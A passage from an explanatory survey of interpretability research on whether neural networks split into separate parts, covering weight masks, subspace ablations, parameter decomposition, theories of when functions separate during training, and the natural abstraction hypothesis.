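where α sets the pressure to remove weights. The mask either keeps a weight unchanged or sets it to zero, since rescaling weights could turn the network into one that computes something else. At the end, the method keeps every weight whose probability is above one half.

A researcher who has masks for two functions can measure how much they overlap. Suppose addition uses 100 weights and multiplication uses 380, with 60 in common. Dividing the shared weights by the total used by either function gives 60/420, or 14%, while dividing by the size of the smaller mask gives 60%, so the same overlap can look small or large depending on the denominator. Because nobody knows how much overlap to expect, Csordás and colleagues rely mainly on how performance changes when they remove the weights.

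Researchers tested whether a network uses different weights for different functions by training networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the answer. Both operations shared the same inputs and outputs, and an extra input selected between them. The weights used for addition and those used for multiplication overlapped more in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers. When the researchers kept only the addition weights in an ordinary feedforward network, it tended to add even when the extra input selected multiplication. In the same test, an LSTM, a type of network that processes its input step by step, tended to give invalid answers, which suggests that it had mixed the two operations more closely.

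The researchers also tested whether a network reuses one part when it has to compute the same function twice. They trained networks to compute a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. The networks learned two separate adders instead of reusing one. Removing the weights for a + b from the feedforward network cut its accuracy on that sum to 20% and left accuracy on c + d at 94%. For the LSTM, the figures were 2% and 100%. The feedforward network could have used the same weights for both sums, because the researchers gave it only one pair of numbers at a time.

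This fits poorly with the idea that a network's parts can be predicted from a list of the concepts in its task. A person describing the task would mention addition once, but the division into parts depended more on where the numbers entered and left the network than on the operation performed on them. Csordás and colleagues found something similar with SCAN, a dataset of written commands that a model must translate into sequences of actions. LSTMs and transformers both used some weights only for particular combinations of commands, although the same rules governed every combination.

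A researcher using a mask has to choose the function in advance. The mask only shows that the remaining weights are enough to perform that function, and the full network may also use many other weights for it.

### Separating functions inside the activations

Neurons and individual weights may both be the wrong units to look at. Suppose a network has to pass on two unrelated quantities, a and b, and its two hidden neurons compute

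h₁ = a + b and h₂ = a − b

Removing either neuron, h₁ or h₂, damages both quantities, a and b. But a equals (h₁ + h₂)/2 and b equals (h₁ − h₂)/2, so each quantity has its own direction, and removing one direction leaves the other quantity intact. If the output neurons compute these two formulas, the best split of the network into two groups has an n-cut of 1. A network that represented a and b with separate neurons would compute the same function with an n-cut of 0.

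Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, turn this idea into a hierarchy. They look for a matrix Q that rewrites a list of activations h as

Qh = [z_A, z_B, z_rest]

where z_A contains what function A needs, z_B contains what function B needs, and z_rest contains everything else. The level of modularity depends on what Q may do:

- *Unit-level:* Q may only reorder the neurons, so each function must have neurons of its own.
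- *Orthogonal:* Q may rotate the activations, which is enough to separate a + b and a − b.
- *Linear:* Q may also stretch and skew them, within a limit. If h₁ = a + b and h₂ = b, no rotation isolates both quantities, but subtraction does, because a = h₁ − h₂.

Reordering is a special case of rotation, and rotation is a special case of a general linear map. A network that is modular at the unit level is therefore also modular at the levels of rotations and general linear maps.

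For their recurrent networks, which process an input over many time steps, Saha and colleagues tested the separation by ablation. They borrowed a standard from neuroscience called double dissociation, where damaging one region impairs one ability and spares another, while damaging a different region does the reverse. Their index is

DDI = smaller intended drop in accuracy − larger unintended drop

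and they set it to zero if the result is negative. In one experiment, ten networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour and had to report whichever one a context signal selected. The networks were about 87% accurate on both. Removing the motion directions cut accuracy on motion to 51% and on colour to 84%. Removing the colour directions cut accuracy on colour to 56% and on motion to 85%. The smaller intended drop is 31 points and the larger unintended drop is just under 4, so the index is about 0.28. That is a large value for this task, since guessing gives 50% and even a perfect separation would score only about 0.37. Reordering or rotating the neurons gave scores near zero.

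The clearest disagreement between levels came from networks that learned 11 cognitive tasks. Saha and colleagues compared two tasks that share no computation: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. They trained some networks with softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, and others with tanh.

| Activation function | Unit-level DDI | Orthogonal DDI | Linear DDI |
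|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

The same tanh network is not modular by one definition but quite modular by another. Searching more thoroughly for the best way to assign its neurons to the two tasks raised the unit-level score only to 0.08.

In the motion and colour networks, the real maps scored 0.26, far above two controls that tested whether a flexible enough map could separate anything. Maps that stretched the activations by the same amounts in random directions scored 0.0009 on average, and maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.010. The method also failed, as it should, when one task was the other plus a memory delay, where the best linear score was 0.05 with softplus and zero with tanh.

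The evidence is weaker for vision and language models, because Saha and colleagues didn't ablate anything in them. They trained Q on pairs of images that shared either their content or their artistic style, then looked up each test image's nearest neighbours within each set of directions. In Swin-Base, an image transformer, 16 times as many neighbours matched the test image's style in the style directions as in the content directions, and five times as many matched its content in the content directions as in the style directions. These ratios were 7.2 and 2.6 with rotations, and both were close to 1 with reordering. ResNets, an older family of image networks, showed little separation at any level.

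In the language models, the researchers tried to separate a sentence's grammatical structure from its meaning. They scored each method by how much more accurately the right directions found a matching sentence than the wrong ones did, divided by the right directions' accuracy. For the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, reordering neurons scored 0.33 for grammar and 0.16 for meaning, rotation scored 0.85 and 0.67, and a general linear map scored 0.94 and 0.66. Grammar and meaning evidently share neurons in this model but have largely separate directions.

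But the model may not use those directions separately. Looking up neighbours depends on distances, and a linear map can enlarge a faint difference until it dominates them. Some of the maps for Swin-Base stretched certain directions roughly 10,000 times as much as others. The separation disappeared when Saha and colleagues shuffled the labels, so it reflects real structure in the activations, but the rest of the network may barely use that structure.

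### Splitting the weights into simple pieces

Masks and subspaces both require a researcher to name a function first. Parameter decomposition doesn't. It rewrites each weight matrix as a sum of parameter subcomponents:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term in the sum measures how far the incoming activations point along its vector v and outputs its vector u scaled by the result. The sum resembles the singular value decomposition from the theory of learning order, but it can have more terms than the matrix has rows or columns, so it can describe overlapping computations separately.

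The method has three aims. *Faithfulness* means the pieces add up to the original weights. *Minimality* means the network needs as few of them as possible on each input. *Simplicity* means each piece contains as little machinery as possible, which rules out treating the whole network as one piece.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) explain in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* why the earlier, attribution-based version of parameter decomposition was impractical. Each piece was as large as the entire network, so memory ran out quickly. Researchers had to choose in advance how many pieces an input would use. The method also used gradients to estimate which pieces mattered, and gradients are often a poor guide to the effect of removing a piece.

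The stochastic version uses the small subcomponents above and trains an extra function to predict each one's causal importance, g, on each input. A value of 1 means that the network needs the subcomponent, and 0 means that it can do without it. During training, the method multiplies each subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent stays at full strength. If g is 0, it can end up at any strength from nothing to full. Training tries to keep the output the same whatever r turns out to be, while a penalty pushes every g towards zero. This recovered the known mechanisms in a set of toy models, including some that the attribution-based version couldn't handle.

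Deleting all the unneeded subcomponents together would be a much weaker test than masking them randomly. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Deleting both changes nothing, so both look unnecessary, but deleting either one alone changes the output by 5. Random masks usually weaken the two by different amounts, so the output changes.

Random masks work less well when an error is spread across many subcomponents. Suppose 50 supposedly unneeded subcomponents each add 0.1 to the output and another 50 each subtract 0.1. Random masks typically shift the output by about 0.3, but removing only the 50 that subtract shifts it by 5. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore add an adversarial search, which adjusts the r values to do as much damage as possible. They had found that decompositions trained without this search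 could fail badly when tested with it. Their new method minimises a weighted sum of five terms.

| Loss term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output under the most damaging masks the search finds |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output under random masks |
| Importance minimality | Needing many subcomponents on one input (the sum of gᵖ) |
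| Frequency minimality | Needing one subcomponent on many inputs |
| Weight difference | The squared gap between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents |

The frequency term is meant to keep subcomponents simple. Without it, one subcomponent could combine two unrelated jobs that never occur on the same input. If a subcomponent matters on n tokens and g is always 0 or 1, its penalty is proportional to n·log₂(1 + n). Ignoring the constant factor, one subcomponent that matters on eight tokens has a penalty of 25.4, while two that matter on four tokens each have a combined penalty of 18.6, so splitting the jobs lowers the penalty.

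### What the decomposition found in a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. The method divided 24 weight matrices into about 10,000 active subcomponents, an average of 205 of which mattered for any one token. Keeping only those made the model noticeably worse, raising its loss from 2.71 to 2.94, about what the original model had reached after 12% of its training compute.

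The number of subcomponents doesn't seem to depend only on the settings. When the researchers gave the method eight times as much capacity, it still used between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents by the stricter count they applied in this test. They also trained transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but imitate an MLP layer. By contrast, these used more features as their dictionaries grew, often by splitting one feature into several.

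Many subcomponents in the attention layers span multiple heads. One head in the second layer attends mostly to the previous token, and a researcher studying heads would probably call it the previous-token head. The decomposition instead found one subcomponent in the query weights and one in the key weights that together produce this behaviour in several heads. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens. Treating each head as a separate part would therefore divide what the decomposition identifies as a single mechanism.

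The researchers also studied how the model closes a bracket. Given "< u , v", the model assigned a probability of 0.547 to ">". Removing two subcomponents from late MLP layers lowered this to 0.046, and the model shifted towards other closing symbols, such as a round bracket. This suggests that the model uses at least partly different subcomponents to represent that a bracket is open and that it is an angle bracket, although the "<" symbol conveys both.

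To find out how many subcomponents take part in this prediction, the researchers pruned as many as they could. Fourteen were enough to give the right answer, but it took 158 to keep the answer right under adversarial masks. The smaller set failed completely under adversarial masking, so it left out much of what the real model was doing.

Another experiment with the same prediction shows how misleading the easier test can be. When the researchers removed the relevant attention outputs in the second layer of the real model, the probability of ">" fell from 0.547 to 0.015. When they removed them from the set of 158 and switched off everything outside it, the probability stayed at almost 1, so the easier test would have classed an essential step as unnecessary. With adversarial masking, the probability fell to 0.021, close to the result in the real model.

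Bushnaq and colleagues argue that any method that switches off everything outside a chosen set can find a small circuit that gets the right answer in a different way from the full network. This is a reason for caution about weight masks like those of Csordás and colleagues. In one of Bushnaq and colleagues' examples, six subcomponents predicted "her" in "The princess lost her crown" with a probability of 0.895, compared with 0.586 for the full model. The small circuit probably leaves out whatever made the full model less certain.

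Perfect robustness to the adversarial test may be too much to require. Even if the 100 small contributions in the earlier example are harmless noise, a search can add them up into a large error. When evaluating a decomposition, the researchers therefore use one set of masks for a whole batch of text, which makes it harder to exploit the noise on a single input. The decomposition still breaks down under a longer search. The KL divergence, which measures how far the output probabilities moved and is 0 when nothing changes, was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160. The researchers don't yet know how much robustness a good decomposition should have.

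### Following parts through training

Most of this evidence comes from finished models. The clustering researchers measured n-cut just before pruning and at the end of training, and compared it with the scores of separate untrained networks. These measurements can show a change but not when it happened. Csordás and colleagues trained their masks on finished, frozen networks. Saha and colleagues used only the final checkpoint of the Pythia models, and they list how subspaces change during training as an open question. Bushnaq and colleagues also decomposed a finished model.

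Clustering would be the easiest method to repeat at every checkpoint because it needs only the weights. Masks and subspaces have to be trained again each time, but a researcher could use the same tasks throughout and compare the scores. Parameter decomposition takes much more compute. The extra network that predicts causal importance had eight layers with a width of 2,048, while the language model had four layers with a width of 768.

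Matching subcomponents between checkpoints would be difficult too. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the same finished model from different random starts and compared each subcomponent with its closest match in another run. The average similarity was 0.28, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.01 for untrained decompositions. They suspect that a network may have many equally good decompositions. If so, a subcomponent that seems to appear between two checkpoints might only be a new way of dividing weights that had hardly changed.

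One way around this would be to decompose the model once and keep the result fixed. A researcher could then describe each training update as strengthening some known subcomponents, weakening others or adding something none of them covers. Bushnaq and colleagues propose this as future work.

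## When concepts become separate parts and when they stay mixed

A network's parts don't always match a sensible description of its task. When Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add two pairs of numbers, the networks learned two separate adders where one would have been enough. There are several theories for predicting from the data when a network will separate two functions or concepts. They rest on quite different assumptions, and all are easiest to test in networks much simpler than a language model.

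### Shared pathways learn faster

Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022) study gated linear networks in *The Neural Race Reduction*. These networks add gates to the kind of deep linear network that has an exact solution for learning order. The gates switch neurons or connections on and off for each input, which lets the network compute nonlinear functions. A ReLU neuron behaves similarly, except that its own input opens or closes the gate.

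A pathway is a chain of connections from input to output. While its gates are open, it is an ordinary deep linear network, so it learns faster when the examples it processes contain stronger correlations. Several pathways can share the same weights. Shared weights receive a gradient from every task that uses them, so they grow faster than weights used for only one task.

Suppose a network receives an animal's name in English or French and has to list its properties in English or French. This gives four routes, all equally common in training, and the facts about animals are the same on each. The network could use a dedicated pathway for every route or send all four through one shared hidden layer. Let B₁ be the strength of one mode in the input weights and also in the output weights, and let B₂ be its strength in the hidden weights, so the whole pathway has strength B₂B₁². With M languages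 and P routes through each hidden layer, Saxe and colleagues derive

τ dB₁/dt = (√P/M²) · B₂B₁ · (S − B₂B₁²D)

τ dB₂/dt = (P/M²) · B₁² · (S − B₂B₁²D)

where S is the strength of the mode in the correlations between inputs and outputs, and D its strength in the inputs themselves. Here M is 2, and P is 4 for the shared layer and 1 for a dedicated pathway. If S, D and τ are all 1 and both strengths start at 0.1, the shared pathway reaches half its final strength at about t = 14 and a dedicated one at about t = 37. At t = 14, a dedicated pathway is still below 1% of its final strength. In a network that contains both kinds, the shared pathway therefore removes most of the error before the dedicated ones have grown, and leaves them little to learn. This is the "race" in the theory's name.

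The size of the advantage depends on how many routes appear in training. In simulations with ten kinds of input and ten kinds of output, the networks reliably learned the shared solution once each input was trained with about 40% of the outputs. They then also worked on routes they had not been trained on. Saxe and colleagues found a similar threshold with rotated and scrambled versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images.

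The race may help explain why two separate adders formed instead of a shared one. Each pair of numbers always went to its own output, so sharing an adder would have sped up learning only in the hidden weights. The input and output weights would still have served one sum each.

### Which gates a network forms by itself

Saxe and colleagues chose the gates in advance, so their theory can compare arrangements but doesn't show which ones an ordinary network can reach. In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) looked for the gated linear network that best imitates a ReLU network during training.

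The first task has four points that no straight boundary can separate correctly using the first two inputs, but a third input, of size Δ, is enough to determine the answer. A network can solve the task with two pathways that use the third input, or with four pathways, one for each point. The two-pathway solution works for any Δ above zero, but the theory predicts that the four-pathway solution becomes faster when Δ falls below √(2/3), or about 0.82. The ReLU networks switched at roughly that value, so they behaved like the faster solution even when the simpler one still worked.

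In a larger task with three contexts, some of an item's properties applied in every context and others in only one. The network formed one pathway for the common properties and three others that were each active in two contexts. No neuron was specific to one context. Each pathway produced some wrong outputs, which the others cancelled. Jarvis and colleagues show that, for this dataset and a single hidden layer, no other arrangement available to the network learns as fast.

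With four or five contexts, each pathway was active in all but one, so sharing increased. Adding a second hidden layer didn't change the overall pattern, but it made the timing vary between runs. In this task the data determine the parts, but listing the contexts wouldn't reveal them.

The race also requires small initial weights. When Saxe and colleagues used large ones, the networks fitted all the trained routes but represented each kind of input separately and failed on the untrained routes. In *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, Jarvis, Lee and colleagues found that imbalanced initial weights can favour specialised neurons. The same data can therefore lead to shared or separate parts, depending on the initial weights.

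### Separate neurons and the range of the data

In *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) compare possible representations for a network that has already learned its task, ignoring how fast it learned. Their theory covers linear networks whose neurons, like biological ones, can't have negative activity. Among the networks that preserve the value of every variable, they look for the one with the smallest squared activity and weights. Ordinary machine learning has rough equivalents in ReLU, which rules out negative activity, and weight decay, a common training penalty that keeps weights small.

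Suppose two variables, s₁ and s₂, each range from −1 to 1. Two separate neurons could have activities s₁ + 1 and s₂ + 1, where adding 1 keeps them from going negative. A mixed neuron would have activity s₁ + s₂ + b, where b is just large enough to keep it from going negative. If both variables can be −1 at once, b has to be 2. If their sum never falls below −1, b can be 1. The mixed neuron couldn't represent both variables alone, so other neurons would have to supply the missing information. The table compares the average squared activity for three small datasets.

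| Points in the dataset | Independent variables? | Mixed neuron | Two separate neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| The corners (±1, ±1) | Yes | 6 | 4 |
| The edge points (±1, 0) and (0, ±1) | No | 2 | 3 |
| All eight points | No | 5.5 | 3.5 |

Separate neurons are more efficient in the first and third datasets. The variables in the third dataset are dependent, since one is never 0 when the other is. But their extreme values still occur in every combination, which matters more than the dependence.

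For two variables, the exact condition for separate neurons is that every mixture w₁s₁ + w₂s₂, with neither weight zero, satisfies

m² + 2w₁w₂c > (w₁ · min s₁)² + (w₂ · min s₂)²

where m is the lowest value of the mixture in the data and c is the covariance of the two variables. (The formula assumes that both variables average zero and that neither has a minimum further from zero than its maximum.) In the edge-point dataset, the mixture s₁ + s₂ has m = −1 and c = 0, and the condition fails because 1 is less than 2. Correlation does appear in the formula, but if all combinations of extreme values occur, the cheapest representation is separate however the variables depend on each other. Dorrell and colleagues also built a dataset where removing a single point was enough to make the best representation mixed.

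The theory predicts that removing the corners of a dataset should cause more mixing than removing points from the middle or adding correlations. To test this in nonlinear networks, Dorrell and colleagues used images with one lit pixel. The network had to report which of nine regions contained the pixel ("where") and which of nine positions it had within that region ("what"). When "what" and "where" were independent, the neurons separated them, but only with ReLU and penalties on activity and weights. Removing corners from the set of combinations caused heavy mixing, while removing the diagonal or adding correlations between the two outputs caused much less. The same pattern appeared in two further experiments, one with realistic rendered images.

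Recurrent networks gave similar results. The researchers trained some of them to produce two waves of different frequencies. If the waves are cos t and cos 2t, they can never both be −1, because cos 2t is 1 whenever cos t is −1. One corner of the square of possible values is therefore missing, and the networks used mixed neurons. If the ratio of the frequencies is irrational, the waves come arbitrarily close to every combination of values, and the networks used separate neurons. This held for both linear and nonlinear recurrent networks.

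The theory requires perfect reconstruction, so a combination that occurs once in a billion examples counts as much as a common one. Dorrell and colleagues show that when the network is allowed some error, the best representation ignores very rare combinations. How rare a combination must be to be ignored depends on how the network trades accuracy against activity.

### Five hidden factors in a transformer

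A transformer's residual stream can contain negative numbers, and rotating it leaves its total squared activity unchanged. Keeping activity low therefore doesn't favor aligning concepts with individual numbers in the stream, though concepts can still have separate directions. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) tests whether concepts get separate directions, using artificial data with a known hidden structure.

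Five random processes, or factors, generated the data. Each had a hidden state that changed over time, and each emitted one symbol per step. Three factors had three possible symbols and two had four, which gives 3³ × 4² = 432 combinations. Every combination had its own token, so the model might receive token 347 with no indication that it stood for five separate symbols.

To predict the next token, the model must track what the earlier tokens imply about the hidden states. Each factor's state takes three numbers to describe. A joint representation covers every combination of the five factors' states, which takes 3⁵ = 243 numbers. One constraint, like the rule that probabilities add up to 1, reduces these to 242 dimensions. A factored representation describes each factor separately, so with the same constraint it needs only two dimensions per factor, or ten in total. If the factors are independent,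 the factored representation loses no information.

The main model had four layers and a residual stream 120 numbers wide. At the start of training, about 100 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in its activations. This number fell below ten early in training and then settled at 11. A joint representation would need 135. The main model's stream is too narrow for that, so the comparison would be unfair on its own, but models with a stream 480 numbers wide also used a factored representation.

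Shai and colleagues then varied one factor's symbols at a time, keeping the other four factors fixed, to see which directions each factor used. By the end of training, the dimensions of the five sets of directions added up to 14, and the sets together spanned 12, so they overlapped only slightly. They had overlapped heavily at the start. Much of the separation was already present in the token embeddings, the lists of numbers the model assigns to tokens before the first layer. The model learned which tokens shared a symbol only from the order in which tokens occurred.

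In another experiment, the model still separated the factors even though they formed a chain, with each one depending on those above it. The theory doesn't require full independence, only that the factors stay independent once the observed token is known.

The researchers then broke that weaker condition too by replacing some tokens with random ones. The input doesn't show which tokens are real, so the model's estimates of the five hidden states become linked, and a factored representation loses information. At every noise level, the models' representations still shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred steps. They stayed that size when there was little noise, but slowly expanded when there was more, as the models' predictions improved. In these noisier runs, the factors were most separate early in training, so the final checkpoint alone wouldn't reveal that stage.

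Shai and colleagues interpret this as a built-in preference for separating factors. It could also reflect a more general tendency to learn strong, simple patterns first, since the links between factors are probably a weaker signal than the factors themselves. Other architectures showed the effect less clearly. Simple recurrent networks matched the transformers at small widths, but the distinction blurred as they got wider, and in LSTMs it blurred at even smaller widths.

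These findings are about activations. A model could store five factors in separate directions and still update all of them with the same attention heads. It would then have separate features without separate modules.

### Learning one task before another

In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) found that changing the order of the training data changed which components performed the task. They trained two-layer transformers to copy either the first or the last token of a five-token string. Each sequence contained four solved examples followed by a new string, and the model had to infer from the examples which token to copy. In balanced runs, each rule applied to half the sequences throughout training. In imbalanced runs, the copy-last rule applied to 90% of the sequences at first, and this share fell steadily to 50%.

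All 100 imbalanced models learned both tasks well enough to solve new sequences, compared with 22 of the 100 balanced ones. In the successful models, the researchers then replaced the output of the second attention layer with its average. Balanced models dropped to 52% accuracy on copy-first and 43% on copy-last, about what they would get by guessing between the two tokens. Imbalanced models dropped to 2% on copy-first but kept 99% on copy-last.

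A second test gave the models examples of the wrong rule, then replaced one component's activations with those from a run with the right examples. In balanced models, replacing the input to the second attention layer's keys was enough to recover both tasks. In imbalanced models, this mostly recovered copy-first, while copy-last depended more on the second MLP layer. The two circuits still partly overlapped.

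This affected later training. When Bruijns and colleagues fine-tuned the models to refuse one of the tasks, balanced models also refused the other task for a while, but imbalanced models rarely did. In a separate experiment with an artificial language, models that saw mostly rule-following sentences early in training developed more localised representations of the rules.

The neural race may explain this. In a balanced run, both tasks contribute gradients to a shared pathway from the start. In an imbalanced run, the network has largely learned copy-last before copy-first contributes much, so it may learn copy-first wherever it can still reduce the error.

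Besides order, the runs differed in their share of copy-last sequences, which averaged 70% in the imbalanced runs and 50% in the balanced ones. Balanced training also occasionally produced separate circuits under some settings. Starting with copy-first instead gave equivalent results, which rules out an explanation specific to copying the last token.

### Clustering penalties and competition

Researchers can also push a network towards separate parts directly. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, divide the neurons into groups of equal size before training and minimise

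prediction loss − λC

where C is the share of squared weight that connects neurons in the same group, and λ sets how much this matters. Without the penalty, even a search for the best two groups in a CIFAR-10 network put only 60% of the squared weight inside them, compared with 50% for a random split. With it, a small transformer learned modular addition, in which totals wrap around as on a clock, while every component split completely into groups. In an image classifier, one group became both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks.

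Golechha and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 small, an early language model, on Wikipedia text, using four groups in the model's MLP layers. Most predictions then needed only one or two of the groups, whereas many needed three or four after ordinary fine-tuning on the same text.

Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Dynamics of Specialization in Neural Modules under Resource Constraints*, found that the modules in networks with modular wiring did not, in general, specialise in separate functions. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, therefore don't change the wiring and instead make groups of neurons compete for inputs. For each image, only the most active group in a layer stays on. One penalty encourages a clear winner for each image, and another encourages equal use of all groups across a batch, so that the same group doesn't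 win every time. Neither penalty uses the image's label.

Image classifiers with four groups in one layer reached 57.8% accuracy on 100 categories, compared with 58.8% for an ordinary network. Specialisation was measured by mutual information, which is how much information the most active group gives about an image's category. With four groups, it ranges from 0 to a maximum of 1.39. The score was 0.65 with competition, 0.05 with the clustering penalty and 0.04 with ordinary training. Categories of the same broad kind, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a group about three times as often as expected by chance.

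The ablation results are less one-sided. Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each category to the group that most often had the highest activity on it. They then removed each group and measured how much further accuracy fell on that group's categories than on the rest.

| Training | Extra loss, second hidden layer | Extra loss, third hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 11.0 points | 18.2 points |
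| Clustering penalty | 21.9 points | 13.9 points |
| Ordinary | 10.6 points | 6.8 points |

In the second layer, competition did hardly better than ordinary training, although its mutual information score was many times as high. The clustering penalty gave the largest gap there, but its categories were unevenly divided among the groups. This makes the comparison harder to interpret. Knowing which group responds to a category evidently doesn't show how much the network depends on that group.

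When the researchers kept the penalties but left all four groups switched on during training, the groups still became associated with particular categories. However, each group worked poorly alone because it had learned to rely on the others. Competition within the first of the three hidden layers reduced accuracy, but not within the later two. Early features may be useful for too many categories to be divided among groups without losing accuracy.

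In all these experiments, the researchers set the number of groups, and the data affect only what each group does. Two other approaches do not fix the number in advance. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) place each neuron at a point in space and penalise long connections, which moderately reduces performance. Small networks that steered an agent around a grid developed separate modules for horizontal and vertical movement. In one task, where the agent had to reach the correct one of two keys, both modules continued to use the correct key's identity however strong the penalty was, because neither could work without it.

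A penalty can also help when the useful division isn't visible in the inputs. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) describes a task where the network had to mix its inputs before applying four independent functions, and most layers formed four modules. Simple sparsity may sometimes be enough. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026), a network trained to use few weights learned five related calculations on the same inputs, including a + b and ab, and formed groups of weights selective for particular calculations. But each calculation had its own outputs, as in the experiment with two adders.

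### What is unknown about large language models

To apply the range condition to a language model, someone would need to list the variables the model represents and the combinations in which they occur. For example, a noun can be singular or plural whether or not a bracket is open, so every combination of the two occurs in ordinary text. But position in the text limits bracket depth, because five brackets can't be open by the second token. The condition also concerns individual neurons whose activity is never negative, so at best it might apply to some neurons inside the MLP layers.

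An incomplete list of concepts can also make neurons look mixed when they aren't. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron ended up tracking one object. Someone who knew about only two of the objects would have concluded that the neurons tracking the third responded to a mixture of the other two. Researchers almost certainly don't know every concept that a large language model represents, so some of the mixing they find could be due to concepts missing from their list.

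The race is also hard to apply, because its predictions depend on which tasks can use the same weights and how often each task occurs. The animal example has four known routes, but nobody has a list of a language model's tasks, and the parts of the model that respond to a given input change during training. Jarvis and colleagues note that a gated network with very many pathways would be as hard to understand as the neurons it was meant to explain.

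Shai and colleagues argue that large models should face stronger pressure to separate factors, because a joint representation of everything in their training data couldn't fit. That is plausible, but it supports only the claim that large models must compress somehow. A model could also compress by dropping rare combinations of factors or by using the same directions for factors that seldom matter together. The experiments mostly used eight-token sequences, with similar results for sequences of up to 101 tokens.

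Bruijns and colleagues cite some indirect evidence about task order in larger models. In the language models studied, skills that emerged at similar times were close together in the residual stream. If this holds generally, the time when a skill forms would partly predict where it ends up. But the pattern might only mean that related skills are learned together and share features. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to train models on the same text in different orders and locate the skills again in each one.

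## Whether the same concepts always produce the same parts

The experiments on initial weights show that small networks trained on the same data can end up with different parts, so the data doesn't always fully determine the parts. Two networks trained on the same data might still learn the same concepts, and a hypothesis from AI alignment research gives a reason to expect this.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

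John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, observes that most details of an object don't matter far away from it. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but knowing how far it has turned is usually enough to predict what the rest of the machine will do. Such a summary is an abstraction. According to Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and many different learners, including people and neural networks, converge on roughly the same ones.

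The hypothesis allows for differences in experience. People who have never encountered snow probably have no concept of it, but Wentworth expects they would quickly recognise it as a distinct thing if they moved somewhere snowy.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, make part of this idea precise. A latent is a variable that a learner doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Suppose the observations come in two parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

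- *Mediation:* P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ). For someone who knows Λ, X₁ contains no further information about X₂.
- *Redundancy:* X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone. In the approximate version, each leaves at most a small amount of uncertainty about Λ.

Suppose someone rolls a die with an unknown bias 1,000 times, where X₁ is the first 500 rolls and X₂ is the rest. The bias meets the first condition because the rolls are independent once you know it, and it approximately meets the second because you can estimate it well from either half. The full list of the first 500 rolls meets only the first condition, since nobody could reconstruct it from the second half. The yes-or-no answer to whether sixes come up more than a sixth of the time usually meets only the second condition. You can normally get that answer from either half, but the first half also shows how strong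 the bias is, which helps predict the second half.

Natural latents don't always exist. For example, two sisters' heights are correlated because of shared genes and upbringing, but neither height alone is enough to work out what those causes were.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that any latent that meets the mediation condition determines any latent that meets the redundancy condition. Intuitively, if X₁ and X₂ each reveal some fact, that fact must be part of whatever connects them. The result also holds approximately. In one of their examples, a coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and someone flips it in two batches of 1,000. The second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about whether most flips in the first batch were heads, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty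 about that majority.

Suppose two learners make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each uses latents that fully explain how X₁ and X₂ are related. If the first learner uses a natural latent, it can always be calculated from the second learner's latents. If both use natural latents, each can be calculated from the other. Wentworth and Lorell also show that this guarantee holds only for natural latents.

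None of this proves that a learner will use a natural latent, but Wentworth and Lorell give two informal reasons to expect it. A natural latent is the smallest variable that meets the mediation condition, so it would suit a system with little room to pass information along. It is also the largest variable that meets the redundancy condition, so it would suit a system that can't rely on any single input.

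### From abstraction to modularity

The hypothesis about concepts also suggests why a network might have separate parts. If two pieces of the world affect each other only through a small summary, a network can model each piece with its own group of weights and pass only the summary between them. In the die example, one group could estimate the bias from the rolls so far, and another could use that estimate to predict the next roll. Such a network would be modular in the graph-clustering sense.

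However, a network that sent every roll to every neuron could predict just as well. Establishing the link therefore requires explaining why evolution or training would favour a modular solution over others that work equally well.

One argument for modularity comes from evolutionary biology and depends on a changing environment. Suppose a network sees two handwritten digits and has to report their sum, and later the task changes to reporting their product. If one part of the network recognises the digits and another does the arithmetic, only the arithmetic part has to change. A network that mixes the two jobs may need changes throughout. When the task keeps switching and there is little time to adapt, the modular network should do better on average, even if the mixed one could eventually do either task equally well. This works only if recognising digits remains useful while the way of combining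 them changes.

It is unclear how far this applies to language models, because the mixture of text they learn from usually changes little for most of their training. Varied text might have a similar effect, because it contains many tasks that share subproblems. But the loss depends only on the final prediction, so if the arithmetic in the example is still poor, gradient descent may alter a digit recogniser that already works well.

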